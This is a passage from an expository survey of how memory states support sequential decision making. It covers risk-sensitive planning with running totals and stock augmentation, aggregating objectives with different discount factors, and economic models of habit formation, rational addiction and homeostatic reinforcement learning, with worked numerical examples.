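Control theorists have studied how much such approximations worsen performance. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) considers an agent that tries to limit the worst possible cost. For each action, it compares two sets of pairs of immediate cost and next summary: those possible given the agent's full memory, and those possible given only the current summary. The summary has error ε if every pair in either set is within ε of some pair in the other. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that planning with such a summary loses only a bounded amount of performance. Small errors can still add up, however. If the only error is in the immediate cost, and it is up to ε at every step, the discounted total can be wrong by ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ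 = 0.9.

*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* argues that a summary of the past built for accurate prediction can require a large memory that contributes little to reward. Its method instead adjusts the memory's update rule and the policy together to increase reward. On five tasks, the method did better than two others that learn predictive summaries of similar size.

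Haskell's theorem assumes that the decision maker's choices don't affect the physical state and that there is a last period. Because of the first assumption, it doesn't directly cover common problems such as a robot moving around an office. But things that choices do affect can go into the memory, as wealth does in several of Haskell's examples. The second assumption is harder to avoid, and Haskell leaves infinite horizons with limited memory to later work.

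For infinite horizons with discounting, Hutter's 2014 paper bounds the number of groups of histories needed to reach any desired accuracy. The same bound holds for every environment with a given discount factor γ and set of actions, however complicated its history-dependence. Two histories go in the same group if each action has nearly the same optimal value in both. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, each value lies between 0 and 10. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives 101 levels, so two actions give at most 10,201 groups, although an accurate policy may need finer rounding.

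However, forming these groups requires already knowing the optimal values. The current group, latest action and latest observation also may not be enough to determine the next group, so an agent might still have to keep its entire history to know which of the 10,201 groups it is in.

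## Running totals, risk and competing discount rates

For a large family of goals, an agent can replace its whole history with one number, the total it has accumulated so far. Suppose a player needs at least 10 points to win a prize and has one choice left, between a sure gain of 1 point and a gamble that gives 5 points with a probability of 30 percent and otherwise nothing. A player with 9 points should take the sure gain, which guarantees the prize. A player with 5 points should gamble, because the sure gain would only bring the total to 6. The options are the same in both cases, so a player who has forgotten the total can't tell which is better.

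Once the state includes the total x, dynamic programming works again. Let Wₙ(x) be the best achievable probability of winning with n choices left. W₀(x) is 1 if x is at least 10 and 0 otherwise, and

Wₙ(x) = max{Wₙ₋₁(x + 1), 0.3Wₙ₋₁(x + 5) + 0.7Wₙ₋₁(x)}

With two choices left and 5 points, taking the sure gain first leaves a 30 percent chance of winning. Gambling first gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51 percent, because the player can gamble again after a loss. With 8 points, taking the sure gain twice guarantees a win. When the state includes the player's points, the goal is an ordinary memoryless reward of 1 for finishing with at least 10 points and 0 otherwise.

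The player could instead store the number of points still needed, so that one table would serve every target. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses an extra target level in this way to turn a probability into an expected reward. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) stores the accumulated cost itself. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total after t steps can be anywhere from 0 to t, so the range a planner must cover widens with time.

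### Attitudes to risk

The same memory handles a cautious agent whose utility is a concave function of its total return, a goal that no memoryless reward on the original states can express. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, give the general recursion. If y is the total so far and U is the utility of the final total, then

Vₙ(s, y) = maxₐ E[Vₙ₋₁(s′, y + r)], with V₀(s, y) = U(y)

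Whether a gambler who bets repeatedly on the same game needs to know the running total depends on the utility function. Suppose each bet either gains or loses the stake, and the chance of winning is 80 percent. If utility is the logarithm of final wealth, the gambler needs the total, because the best stake is always 60 percent of current wealth, which is 60 with 100 in hand and 600 with 1,000. If utility is −e^(−y/20), where y is final wealth, and the gambler can borrow, the best stake is about 13.9 at any level of wealth.

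Exponential utility is an exception because an exponential turns sums into products. If the gambler has y already and goes on to gain z, the utility is

−e^(−(y + z)/20) = e^(−y/20) × (−e^(−z/20))

The past total multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive number. Like the quiz show's doubling card, it changes how much is at stake but not which option is best.

With discounting, a gain of z after t rounds adds only γᵗz to this gambler's total, so the same bet carries less risk later on. At γ = 0.9, the best stake rises from 13.9 at the start to almost 40 after ten rounds. Past winnings still don't affect the best stake, but Bäuerle and Rieder show that the agent has to keep track of how much discounting has occurred. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls this a loss of stationarity, since the best policy is no longer the same at every step. For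 a general utility function, Bäuerle and Rieder's state includes both the total and the elapsed discount.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Banks and engineers often measure risk by the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst fifth. This measure is called *average value-at-risk* or *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR). If a cost is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the worst fifth consists of 9 and 10, so the CVaR is 9.5.

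Working backwards from the end does not minimize CVaR directly, because whether an outcome belongs to the worst fifth depends on everything else that might have happened. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, solved the problem with a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev. For a cost X and a worst share q,

CVaR(X) = minₛ {s + E[max(X − s, 0)] / q}

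Here s is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the cost exceeds it. In the example, s = 5 gives 5 + 1.5/0.2 = 12.5, and s = 8 gives the minimum, 8 + 0.3/0.2 = 9.5.

For any fixed s, the agent only has to minimize an expected function of its total cost, so a running total is enough. Bäuerle and Ott store the part of the threshold that remains. After a cost of c, the new threshold is

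s′ = (s − c) / γ

Dividing by γ converts the remainder into next period's units, since a cost in the next period counts for only γ times as much. The last step is to search for the best starting threshold, which can take a lot of computation because each threshold tried requires solving a whole decision problem and the function to minimize is generally not convex.

Their numerical example is a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, again with an 80 percent chance of winning each. Staking everything each round yields 160 units with a probability of 33 percent and nothing otherwise. This is the best policy for a gambler who averages over the worst 87.7 percent of outcomes, while one who considers only the worst 2.5 percent should never bet. The best policy for the worst 41.6 percent averages 9.63 units over those outcomes, compared with 0 for staking everything, but 17.18 over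 the worst 87.7 percent, compared with 36.91 for staking everything.

A gambler who recalculates the worst 41.6 percent before each round may want to abandon the original plan. Bäuerle and Ott suggest treating the threshold, rather than the percentage, as the gambler's attitude to risk. If the gambler updates the threshold as above, the plan stays optimal and does not depend on outcomes that can no longer occur. But this changes the goal, and a gambler who cares about the worst 41.6 percent still needs a reason to be bound by a threshold chosen before the first round.

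Other researchers stored the risk level q instead of a threshold, and thought this would give optimal policies if they used enough levels. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this can give suboptimal policies for CVaR. Storing one number is enough to optimize CVaR if that number is the threshold.

### Stock augmentation

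Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extended Bäuerle and Ott's method to many other goals. They call the extra number the agent's *stock*, and update it by

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ

This is Bäuerle and Ott's threshold with the sign reversed, because it counts rewards instead of costs. An agent that wants a discounted return of 10 starts with a stock of −10. If γ = 0.9 and its first reward is 4, its stock becomes −6/0.9, or about −6.67. It now needs a return of 6.67, counted from the next step. In general,

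c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ)

so an agent that controls its stock plus its future return also controls its return from the start.

For each state and stock, the method keeps the whole probability distribution of future returns instead of only the average. It then chooses the action whose distribution, shifted by the stock, scores best on the designer's goal. The guarantees depend on three conditions:

- *Indifference to mixtures*: if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it is also at least as good when the start is random.
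- *Indifference to γ*: multiplying all outcomes by γ never reverses a ranking.
- *Lipschitz continuity*: a small change in the distribution changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

The first two conditions are enough when the horizon is finite, and the second holds automatically when there is no discounting. Discounted problems with an infinite horizon call for all three, although Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether the third is strictly necessary. Expected utilities always satisfy the first condition. In the table, x is the initial stock plus the return.

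| Goal | Score | Finite, no discounting | Finite, discounted | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Return close to a target | −\|x\| | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small expected shortfall, also used for CVaR | min(x, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small squared distance from a target | −x² | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| High probability of beating a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
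| High probability of beating a target by a margin m | 1 if x > m, otherwise 0 | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The last row fails with discounting because the stock grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step while m stays fixed. A designer can avoid this by lowering the initial stock by m, which turns the goal into the one in the row above.

Suppose an agent faces a problem with no final step, and at each step it can either collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and get nothing. Its goal is a positive return. Collecting the reward after any finite delay fully achieves this goal, so waiting one more step never seems to do any harm. An agent that reasons this way at every step waits forever and gets a return of 0.

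Marthe and colleagues had shown that, without the stock, dynamic programming can optimize only linear and exponential utilities, even in finite problems without discounting. Adding the stock makes it possible to optimize many more goals, but not exponential utility with discounting, which violates indifference to γ. Bäuerle and Rieder's state can handle that case because it records the total and the elapsed discount separately, whereas the stock combines them into one number.

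If an expected utility satisfies the relevant conditions, a designer can also convert it into an ordinary reward on the enlarged state. For example, if the goal is to land close to a target without discounting, the reward for each step is how much that step reduces the distance to the target. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no such conversion exists for goals that aren't expected utilities. In finite problems without discounting, their method can still optimize some of these goals, such as one that treats every nonzero chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable.

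### Experiments with stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a deep-learning agent, DηN, that takes its stock as an input. They first tested it on a 4×4 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, and gave the same trained agent different target returns by changing its initial stock. Over 30 training runs, its average return was 6.95 for a target of 7, 3.00 for 3 and −7.87 for −8. In a version with only the positive reward and γ = 0.5, the agent learned to delay its visits to the corner so that discounting reduced the return to the target.

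Another grid had a safe exit worth 1 and an exit worth 3 that the agent could reach only through cells that subtracted 2 half the time. The agent took the safe exit when its goal was to maximize the average over a small share of the worst outcomes, and took the risky exit more often as that share grew. It sometimes got a return of 0, which was a mistake under any of these goals. When errors in its estimates made all actions look equally good, it moved at random and its stock became more negative, until no available reward could make up the shortfall.

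They also tested the agent on the video game Pong, asking it for particular score differences instead of the highest one. Over 12 training runs, it averaged 1.90 when asked for 2 and −3.97 when asked for −4, but only 2.26 when asked for 4. These scores were discounted and covered 25 seconds of play instead of the usual thirty minutes. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions a second, a point scored after 25 seconds counts for about 0.32, and one scored after a minute for only 0.07. The agent could therefore do little to change its total later in a long game.

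The researchers could not reproduce the Pong results without *stock editing*, a training technique that replaces the recorded stocks with random ones and recalculates the later values. The ball and paddles move in the same way whatever the agent's stock is, so one recorded sequence of play can show what would have happened from any initial stock. An agent whose memory has a known update rule can therefore learn about histories it has never had, but the failure at 4 suggests that recalculated histories can't fully replace experience of high scores.

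### Two objectives with different discount factors

An agent can also need memory when it combines objectives that are memoryless on their own. Suppose a household robot serves two owners and gives them equal weight today. The patient owner has a discount factor of 0.9, and the impatient owner has a discount factor of 0.5. In today's plan, a unit of benefit three steps from now has a weight of 0.9³ = 0.729 if it goes to the patient owner and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it goes to the impatient owner.

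At that point, the robot will have to choose between 1 unit for the patient owner and 2 for the impatient one. Planning today, it compares 0.729 with 0.25 and favours the patient owner. If it evaluates the choice afresh when the time comes, with equal weights, it compares 1 with 2 and favours the impatient owner. Putting three uneventful steps before the options reverses the preference, which violates temporal gamma-indifference.

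Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that no memoryless way of combining the objectives avoids this problem. The proof has six premises:

1. *Expected utility*: each objective and the combined preference satisfy the four axioms about gambles.
2. *Dynamic consistency*: each of them ranks tomorrow's plans today as it will rank them tomorrow.
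3. *Pareto indifference*: if every objective is indifferent between two plans, the combined preference is too.
4. *Unrestricted domain*: the method of combination works for all objectives that satisfy the first two premises.
5. *Sensitivity*: every objective can affect the combined preference.
6. *History independence*: the combined preference between plans from a given state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

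Pitis points out that history independence enters through the assumption that one can compare plans that start from different states. He does not list it as an axiom.

By Harsanyi's theorem, expected utility and Pareto indifference make the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Take two plans that begin with the same step. From the next step onward, their values differ by D₁ for the patient owner and D₂ for the impatient one. Seen from today, the difference in combined value is

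0.9w₁D₁ + 0.5w₂D₂

Dynamic consistency also gives the combined preference a discount factor of its own, g, so the same difference must equal

g(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If the plans differ only for the patient owner, D₂ is 0 and g must be 0.9. If they differ only for the impatient owner, g must be 0.5. The premises contradict each other because g can't have both values. The contradiction disappears if the discount factors are equal.

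### The procrastinator

Pitis illustrates the conflict with one person who values both work and play. Each day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

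The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Judged from today, play is worth more than work today (0.5 against 0.3), but work is worth more than play tomorrow (0.27 against 0.25). But when tomorrow comes, the person faces the same values again and puts off work for another day. Somebody who always follows the newest plan therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four options.

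Pitis solves this by dropping history independence and letting the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play is then worth 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.27, so the person starts working. The memory state needs only one number for each objective, however long the history.

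The weights in this example depend only on how many days have passed, so the agent only needs to count days, although Pitis describes it as keeping track of past play. It needs to remember what it did only if the discount factors vary with states and actions, as his theorem allows.

### Which premise should go?

One could instead reject a different premise. Expected utility is open to the fairness objection raised by the example of the mother with one treat. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Pitis suggests evaluating all the objectives with the agent's own probabilities, but a robot that did this would serve what its owners would want if they shared its beliefs.

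Fairness also counts against Pareto indifference. Suppose one coin toss decides which of two children gets a treat, while another decides whether both get one or neither does. Each child has an even chance either way and may be indifferent, but a parent might prefer the second toss because it never leaves one child out. These objections are serious but don't concern time, so a parent who rejects either premise because of them still has to decide how to treat a patient child and an impatient one.

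Dropping unrestricted domain helps little, even if a designer has only particular objectives in mind, because the calculation for the two owners used only one pair of discount factors and needed only plans that differ for one owner at a time. A designer could impose the same discount factor on everyone. Pitis leaves open whether any discount factor is objectively correct. If none is, the designer would be overriding at least one owner's preferences. Dropping sensitivity would let the robot ignore an owner, which is consistent but defeats the purpose of serving both.

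The strongest objection is to dynamic consistency. Under Pitis's changing weights, the patient owner's weight is 357 times the impatient owner's after ten steps. The impatient owner will care about benefits at that step as much as ever when it arrives, but the robot will hardly take that owner's benefits into account, because it still acts on the preferences the two owners had at the start. Pitis acknowledges this problem, which economists call a *first-period dictatorship*.

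Pitis's compromise, *historical discounting*, moves the weights part of the way back to their current starting values at each step. A number η from 0 to 1 controls how much of the old weights remains. At η = 1, the person keeps to the original plan forever, and at η = 0, the weights reset fully each day. He tests it on a person whose taste gradually changes, over ten days, from constant play to a day of play every ten days. At η = 0, this person plays for five days before settling into the new pattern, which is worth 2.635 in total by the standards of the first day. At η = 0.9, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The most any plan can achieve by those standards is 3.200, so respecting the later preferences lowers the value to the first day's self by only about 3 percent. The loss is small because the first day's self heavily discounts later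 play and, to a lesser extent, later work. A more patient self would lose more, and Pitis's axioms do not determine how large η should be.

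## Tastes and needs shaped by experience

The person whose taste for play faded over ten days could not speed up or prevent the change, but people's choices often shape what they will want later. Someone who eats out every night comes to expect it, a smoker comes to need cigarettes, and a meal removes the hunger that made it worth having. Economists and neuroscientists model such cases with a memory state, often a single number, that each choice raises or lowers. An agent that foresees this effect may choose very differently from one that doesn't, and the foresighted agent's choices may be better evidence of what is good for it.

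### Habit stocks

If a person consumes c on one day, their *habit stock* z, a weighted average of past consumption, becomes

z′ = az + (1 − a)c

where a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the old stock. Utility depends on the surplus c − z or on the ratio c/z, so the person judges consumption against what they are used to.

Suppose a = 0.5 and the initial stock is 2. If the person consumes 4 on day one, the stock rises to 3, and consuming 4 on day two yields a surplus of 1. If they consume only 3 on day one, the stock rises to 2.5, and consuming 4 on day two yields a surplus of 1.5. The day-two ratios of consumption to stock are 1.33 and 1.6, respectively. If the person consumes 4 every day, the surplus halves each day, from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

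A habit makes a given amount less enjoyable but can make an additional unit more valuable. If utility is the square root of the surplus, a fifth unit on day two adds 0.41 to the utility of the person who consumed 4 units the day before, and 0.36 to that of the person who consumed 3.

The surplus and the ratio differ most when consumption falls. The square root of a negative surplus isn't a real number, so under the surplus form the person can never consume less than the stock, and recent luxuries become necessities. The ratio form allows any positive amount. Many models replace the surplus c − z with c − hz, where h is the strength of the habit. At h = 0 the past has no effect.

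### Planning around a habit

The same person now has 8 units to divide between the two days, and utility is again the square root of the surplus. If they don't realize that consumption raises the stock, they expect it to stay at 2, so they consume 4 each day. The surpluses are then 2 and 1, and total utility is 2.41. Someone who foresees the habit consumes less on the first day and more on the second. Consuming 3 and then 5, for example, gives surpluses of 1 and 2.5 and a total of 2.58, which is almost the best possible.

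In Robert Pollak's 1970 model, past consumption affects what consumers want, but they choose as if present consumption won't affect what they want later. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call this behaviour myopic. In 1973 Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal instead studied plans that take the whole future into account. They introduced the term *adjacent complementarity* for the case where consuming more now makes consumption in the near future more attractive.

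Foresight also complicates the idea that more consumption is better. If utility is the surplus, an extra unit consumed today adds 1 to utility now but subtracts 0.5 tomorrow, 0.25 the day after, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, these losses cancel 82 percent of the gain, and without discounting they cancel all of it. Haskell therefore assumes that higher consumption is better only if future utility stays the same.

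Rozen (2010), in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, worked out which choices would reveal a habit of this form by asking how one could wean somebody off it. Suppose h = 0.6 and a = 0.5, and two people are alike except that one has a habit stock 2 units higher. An extra 1.2 units of consumption on the first day gives the person with the higher stock the same surplus as the other. The extra consumption also sustains part of the habit, so the gap between their stocks shrinks only to 1.6, and the next supplement has to be 0.96. Each later supplement is 20 percent smaller than the one before. With these supplements, the two people rank all plans the same way.

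Rozen characterizes linear habits by the existence of exactly one such stream of compensation. The resulting preferences are dynamically consistent, and the weights on past consumption shrink by a constant factor. Rozen also distinguishes habits that respond to weaning from habits that persist. If h were 1 in this example, the gap would never close and the supplement would stay at 2.

### Habits and the stock market

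Economists became interested in habits partly because of the *equity premium puzzle*. Over the long run, US shares have returned several percentage points a year more than safe government debt. Investors should demand a premium for holding shares if shares do badly when people have to cut their consumption. But national consumption per person varies little from year to year, and Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott found that people would have to be implausibly averse to risk to demand so large a premium.

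Habits make small cuts painful. At c = 4 and z = 3, a 10 percent fall in consumption removes 40 percent of the surplus. If ρ is the usual measure of relative risk aversion, applied to the surplus, then aversion to proportional changes in consumption is

ρc / (c − hz)

With h = 1, it is four times ρ in this example.

*Habit Formation* (Constantinides, 1990) used this effect to resolve the puzzle. In the standard model, a single parameter determines both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to let consumption vary over time. Habit separates the two. People who lose a tenth of their wealth can reduce consumption gradually as the habit fades, instead of cutting it by a tenth at once. Consumption therefore looks smooth even when wealth is risky, and a modest dislike of gambles with wealth is compatible with a large premium.

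John Campbell and John Cochrane's model in *By Force of Habit* (1999) bases the habit on other people's consumption. When consumption falls towards the habit in a recession, investors become more cautious and share prices drop. Given only data on consumption, the model reproduces much of the history of share prices. It also avoids the unrealistically large swings in the safe interest rate over the business cycle that many earlier habit models imply.

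That is a considerable success, but one could object that the model still relies on high risk aversion, which is just less visible because it comes from the habit rather than from ρ. By the formula above, investors with a moderate ρ can still be extremely cautious whenever consumption is close to habit. So the explanation needs independent evidence that habits are strong.

*Habit formation in consumption* (Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2017) collected 597 estimates of habit strength from 81 studies. The average was 0.4, but it was 0.6 in studies of whole economies and only 0.1 in studies of individuals or households. Controlling for 30 features of the studies left the gap at 0.5. When consumption equals the habit stock, a strength of 0.6 multiplies risk aversion by 2.5, while 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.1. If the household studies are right, habit therefore explains little of the equity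 premium.

In *Survey Evidence on Habit Formation*, Zhou (2020) asked Americans to choose between hypothetical lives that differed only in their spending over time. The main estimates use 359 respondents from a first survey and 139 from a second. Their answers implied that about 67 percent of a habit disappears each year, so a is about 0.33 for yearly steps. Other people's past spending accounted for only about 18 percent of the habit, which fits poorly with models like Campbell and Cochrane's, where it accounts for the whole habit.

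Zhou also tested the two usual formulas. Under c − hz, offsetting a one-unit rise in the habit always requires h more units of consumption. Under the ratio form, offsetting a one percent rise in the habit always requires the same percentage increase in consumption. The answers fitted neither pattern, but they showed that a larger habit lowers utility and makes extra consumption more valuable. Hypothetical choices are weaker evidence than real ones, but an experiment that changed people's monthly spending by thousands of dollars for two years would be hard to run.

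### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy applied the same kind of model to cigarettes and heroin, and made the startling claim that even strong addictions are usually rational. By this they meant that addicts have stable preferences and follow a consistent plan that takes account of the future. Their stock S grows with use and wears off at a rate δ:

dS/dt = c − δS

In a harmful addiction, a larger stock lowers utility but raises the value of another dose. The consumer weighs that dose against its *full price*, the market price plus the value of future harm to health, enjoyment and earnings.

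Past use therefore has two opposing effects. It makes the next dose more attractive, but it can also make the next dose more harmful. Let m be the rate at which the stock raises the marginal value of a dose, k the rate at which its marginal harm grows, and σ the person's rate of time preference. Near a steady level of use, more past use leads to more present use if

(σ + 2δ)m > k

Becker and Murphy call someone who meets this condition potentially addicted. Suppose m = 1, k = 1.2 and δ = 0.5. The left side is then 1.1 for a patient person with σ = 0.1, who does not meet the condition, and 1.5 for an impatient person with σ = 0.5, who does. Both foresee the consequences equally well, but the impatient person gives them less weight.

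When past use has a strong enough effect, there is a threshold above which use keeps growing, perhaps to a high stable level, and below which it declines to nothing. This could explain why cigarettes and cocaine have few consistently light users. It also means a temporary shock can have a permanent effect. A soldier may use heroin because of the stress of war, build up a large stock of past use, and remain addicted at home, although most American soldiers who used drugs in Vietnam gave them up when they returned. Strong addictions end abruptly in the model because each reduction in use makes the next dose less valuable, which leads to further reductions.

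The most useful prediction is that smokers respond to expected future prices. If a government announces a cigarette tax that will begin next year, a smoker who expects to smoke less then has less reason to maintain the habit now, so they cut down before the tax begins. A smoker who ignores the future cuts down only once the price rises. Becker and Murphy also predict that a permanent price rise reduces smoking more than a temporary one, and that the effect of a permanent rise grows over time.

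### Do smokers look ahead?

Becker and Murphy cited the response to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. By one estimate, the report had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent after 11 years. That is hard to reconcile with the view that most smokers ignored the future entirely. But it doesn't show that they followed a consistent plan, since people who give too little weight to the future may still respond to news about lung cancer.

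In 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested the prediction about prices with data on US states from 1955 to 1985. Cigarette sales were lower when prices were going to rise the following year, and many later studies found the same. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), Chaloupka found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more myopically.

This method has a serious flaw: it can find addiction to goods that aren't addictive. When Auld and Grootendorst applied it to ordinary foods in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, milk, eggs and oranges appeared to be rationally addictive. In simulations, the method tended to produce such results whenever consumption changed slowly from one period to the next. A positive result for cigarettes is therefore weak evidence for Becker and Murphy's theory, though the theory may still be true.

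*Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) raised further problems. Smokers can respond in advance only to price rises they expect, but states had enacted just 8 of 160 tax changes a full year ahead. The data also recorded sales rather than smoking. Shortly before a 25-cent tax rise in California, monthly sales jumped from 6.68 to 8.71 packs per person as people stocked up. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed trends to differ between states, the relationship in the original data reversed.

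A better test uses the months between a tax's enactment and its start. The data on mothers' smoking came from US birth records, which covered about four million births a year from 1989 to 1996. During those months, an announced rise of 25 cents a pack was associated with about 0.09 fewer cigarettes a day per woman, compared with an average of 1.92. The effect was statistically significant and about 80 percent as large after adjustment for state trends. New mothers are an unusual group of smokers, but this is good evidence that at least some smokers look ahead.

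It is not good evidence that they carry out their plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a version of the model with present bias, the additional preference for immediate rewards, and it also predicted a response to future taxes. Their data could not distinguish the two versions. They preferred the present-biased one because of what smokers say and do about quitting:

- Of high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then.
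- Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who didn't.
- In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit.

A person who keeps to a consistent plan has no reason to destroy money just to make smoking less attractive. Failed attempts to quit are weaker evidence, since someone unsure how hard quitting will be might reasonably try several times.

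Repeated behaviour doesn't always strengthen a habit as these models require. In *How Do Habits Form?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024) found experimentally that completing one health screening raised later screening rates by 32 to 36 percentage points, while a second screening had no detectable further effect. They concluded that a single exposure can establish and sustain a habit. Screening is very different from smoking, and a first visit may simply teach people what to expect, but the result is a reason not to assume that every habit has a gradually growing stock.

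### Disappointment, elation and risk

Experience can also change how willing people are to take risks. In *History-dependent risk attitude*, Dillenberger and Rozen (2015) model a person who faces gambles that unfold in stages. The person classifies each result as elating or disappointing depending on whether the value of the remaining gamble is above or below a threshold. That value depends on the person's attitude to risk, which depends on whether they are elated or disappointed, so the classifications must be consistent with the values they produce.

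Suppose the threshold is 40, and a result leaves the person with an even chance of 100 or nothing. They value this gamble at 45 when feeling bold and at 35 when feeling cautious. If elation made them cautious and disappointment made them bold, neither label would fit, because the gamble would be worth 35 if labelled elating, which is below the threshold, and 45 if labelled disappointing, which is above it. If elation makes them bold and disappointment makes them cautious, either label fits.

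Dillenberger and Rozen prove that their model is equivalent to two patterns of behaviour. People are more averse to risk after disappointment than after elation, and early results have the greatest effect. A win followed by a loss therefore leaves someone more willing to take risks than a loss followed by a win. A habit stock instead gives the most weight to the latest experience. In a market of investors who fit Dillenberger and Rozen's model, share prices are volatile and depend on the order in which good and bad news arrived.

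This person also looks ahead. They value a gamble with several stages by working backwards, using the attitude to risk they will have after each possible result. They may accept less for a chain of gambles than for a single gamble with the same final odds, because an early disappointment would make the later stages seem worse.

Saponaro, in *Risk Taking Under Assimilation and Contrast*, proposes a different mechanism, based on memory and attention. People overlook a risk that resembles earlier ones and give too much attention to one that is very different, so they underreact to gradual changes and overreact to sudden ones. Saponaro found effects of this kind in experiments. The experiments support the idea that past risks affect present choices, but not the claim that early results matter most.

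### Hunger and other needs

A smoker's past use makes the next cigarette more valuable, whereas a diner's last meal makes the next one less valuable, at least for a few hours. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, derive the value of food from the body's need to keep certain quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, near their *set points*. An agent's internal state H lists the current levels. A *drive function* D(H) measures how far they are from the set points, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

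r = D(H) − D(H′)

Suppose the only quantity is energy, and the drive is the square of its distance from the set point. A snack that supplies 2 units has these rewards:

| Energy deficit before the snack | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same snack gives a very hungry animal a reward of 20 but harms a full one. The body already maintains the internal state H, which serves as memory, so the animal doesn't need to keep a record of its meals.

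Needs can also interact. Keramati and Gutkin calculate the drive by raising each distance to a power, adding the results, and taking a root of the sum. With fourth powers and a square root, a single need gives the squared distance used above. If the animal has an energy deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 4, the snack reduces the drive from √(81 + 256) to √(1 + 256), so its reward is about 2.3 instead of 8. Thirst makes food less rewarding in the model, as it does for real animals.

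Could such an agent profit from starving itself to enjoy the next meal? Without discounting, the gains and losses along any path cancel, so the total reward is just the initial drive minus the final one. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return is

D(H₀) − (1 − γ)[D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

Maximizing reward is therefore the same as minimizing the discounted sum of future drives, which is Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the drive starts at 36. Reducing it to zero in one step gives a discounted reward of 36. Letting it rise to 49 first and reducing it to zero in the next step gives −13 + 0.9 × 49, or 31.1.

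The theory also covers needs that haven't arisen yet. In experiments from 1980, rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a particular cue. Over repeated sessions, their temperature fell less and less. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals likewise learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. Warming up briefly moves them away from the set point but prevents a larger deviation later.

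Real animals can't measure the nutrients in food as they swallow it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals instead estimate the coming reduction in drive from taste and other sensations, which would explain why food delivered straight to the stomach is less rewarding than food eaten by mouth. On this account, an animal can also be rewarded for eating food that tastes as if it meets a need but doesn't.

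### Foresight and welfare

| Model | Does the agent foresee how its choices will change its tastes or needs? |
|---|---|
| Pollak's 1970 consumer | No |
| Constantinides, Rozen | Yes |
| Campbell and Cochrane | Its own choices have no effect, because other people's consumption sets the habit |
| Becker and Murphy | Yes |
| Gruber and Köszegi | Yes, but it may not foresee its own impatience |
| Dillenberger and Rozen | Yes |
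| Keramati and Gutkin | Only as far as it has learned to |

Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $5 and does the smoker $3 of future harm. A smoker with full foresight buys packs until the last one gives $8 of immediate enjoyment, enough to cover both the price and the harm. A smoker who ignores the future stops when the last pack is worth $5, and loses $3 on it. A present-biased smoker who halves all future costs stops at $6.50 and loses $1.50. All three pay the same price, so an economist can't work out what they gain from it without knowing or assuming how much they take future harm into account.

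In Becker and Murphy's theory, smokers make no mistake that a government could correct, so a tax should reflect only the harm to other people. They reject the complaint that the theory implies addicts are happy. Many people become addicted after a divorce or a death and are miserable, but according to the theory they would be even more miserable if somebody took the drug away.

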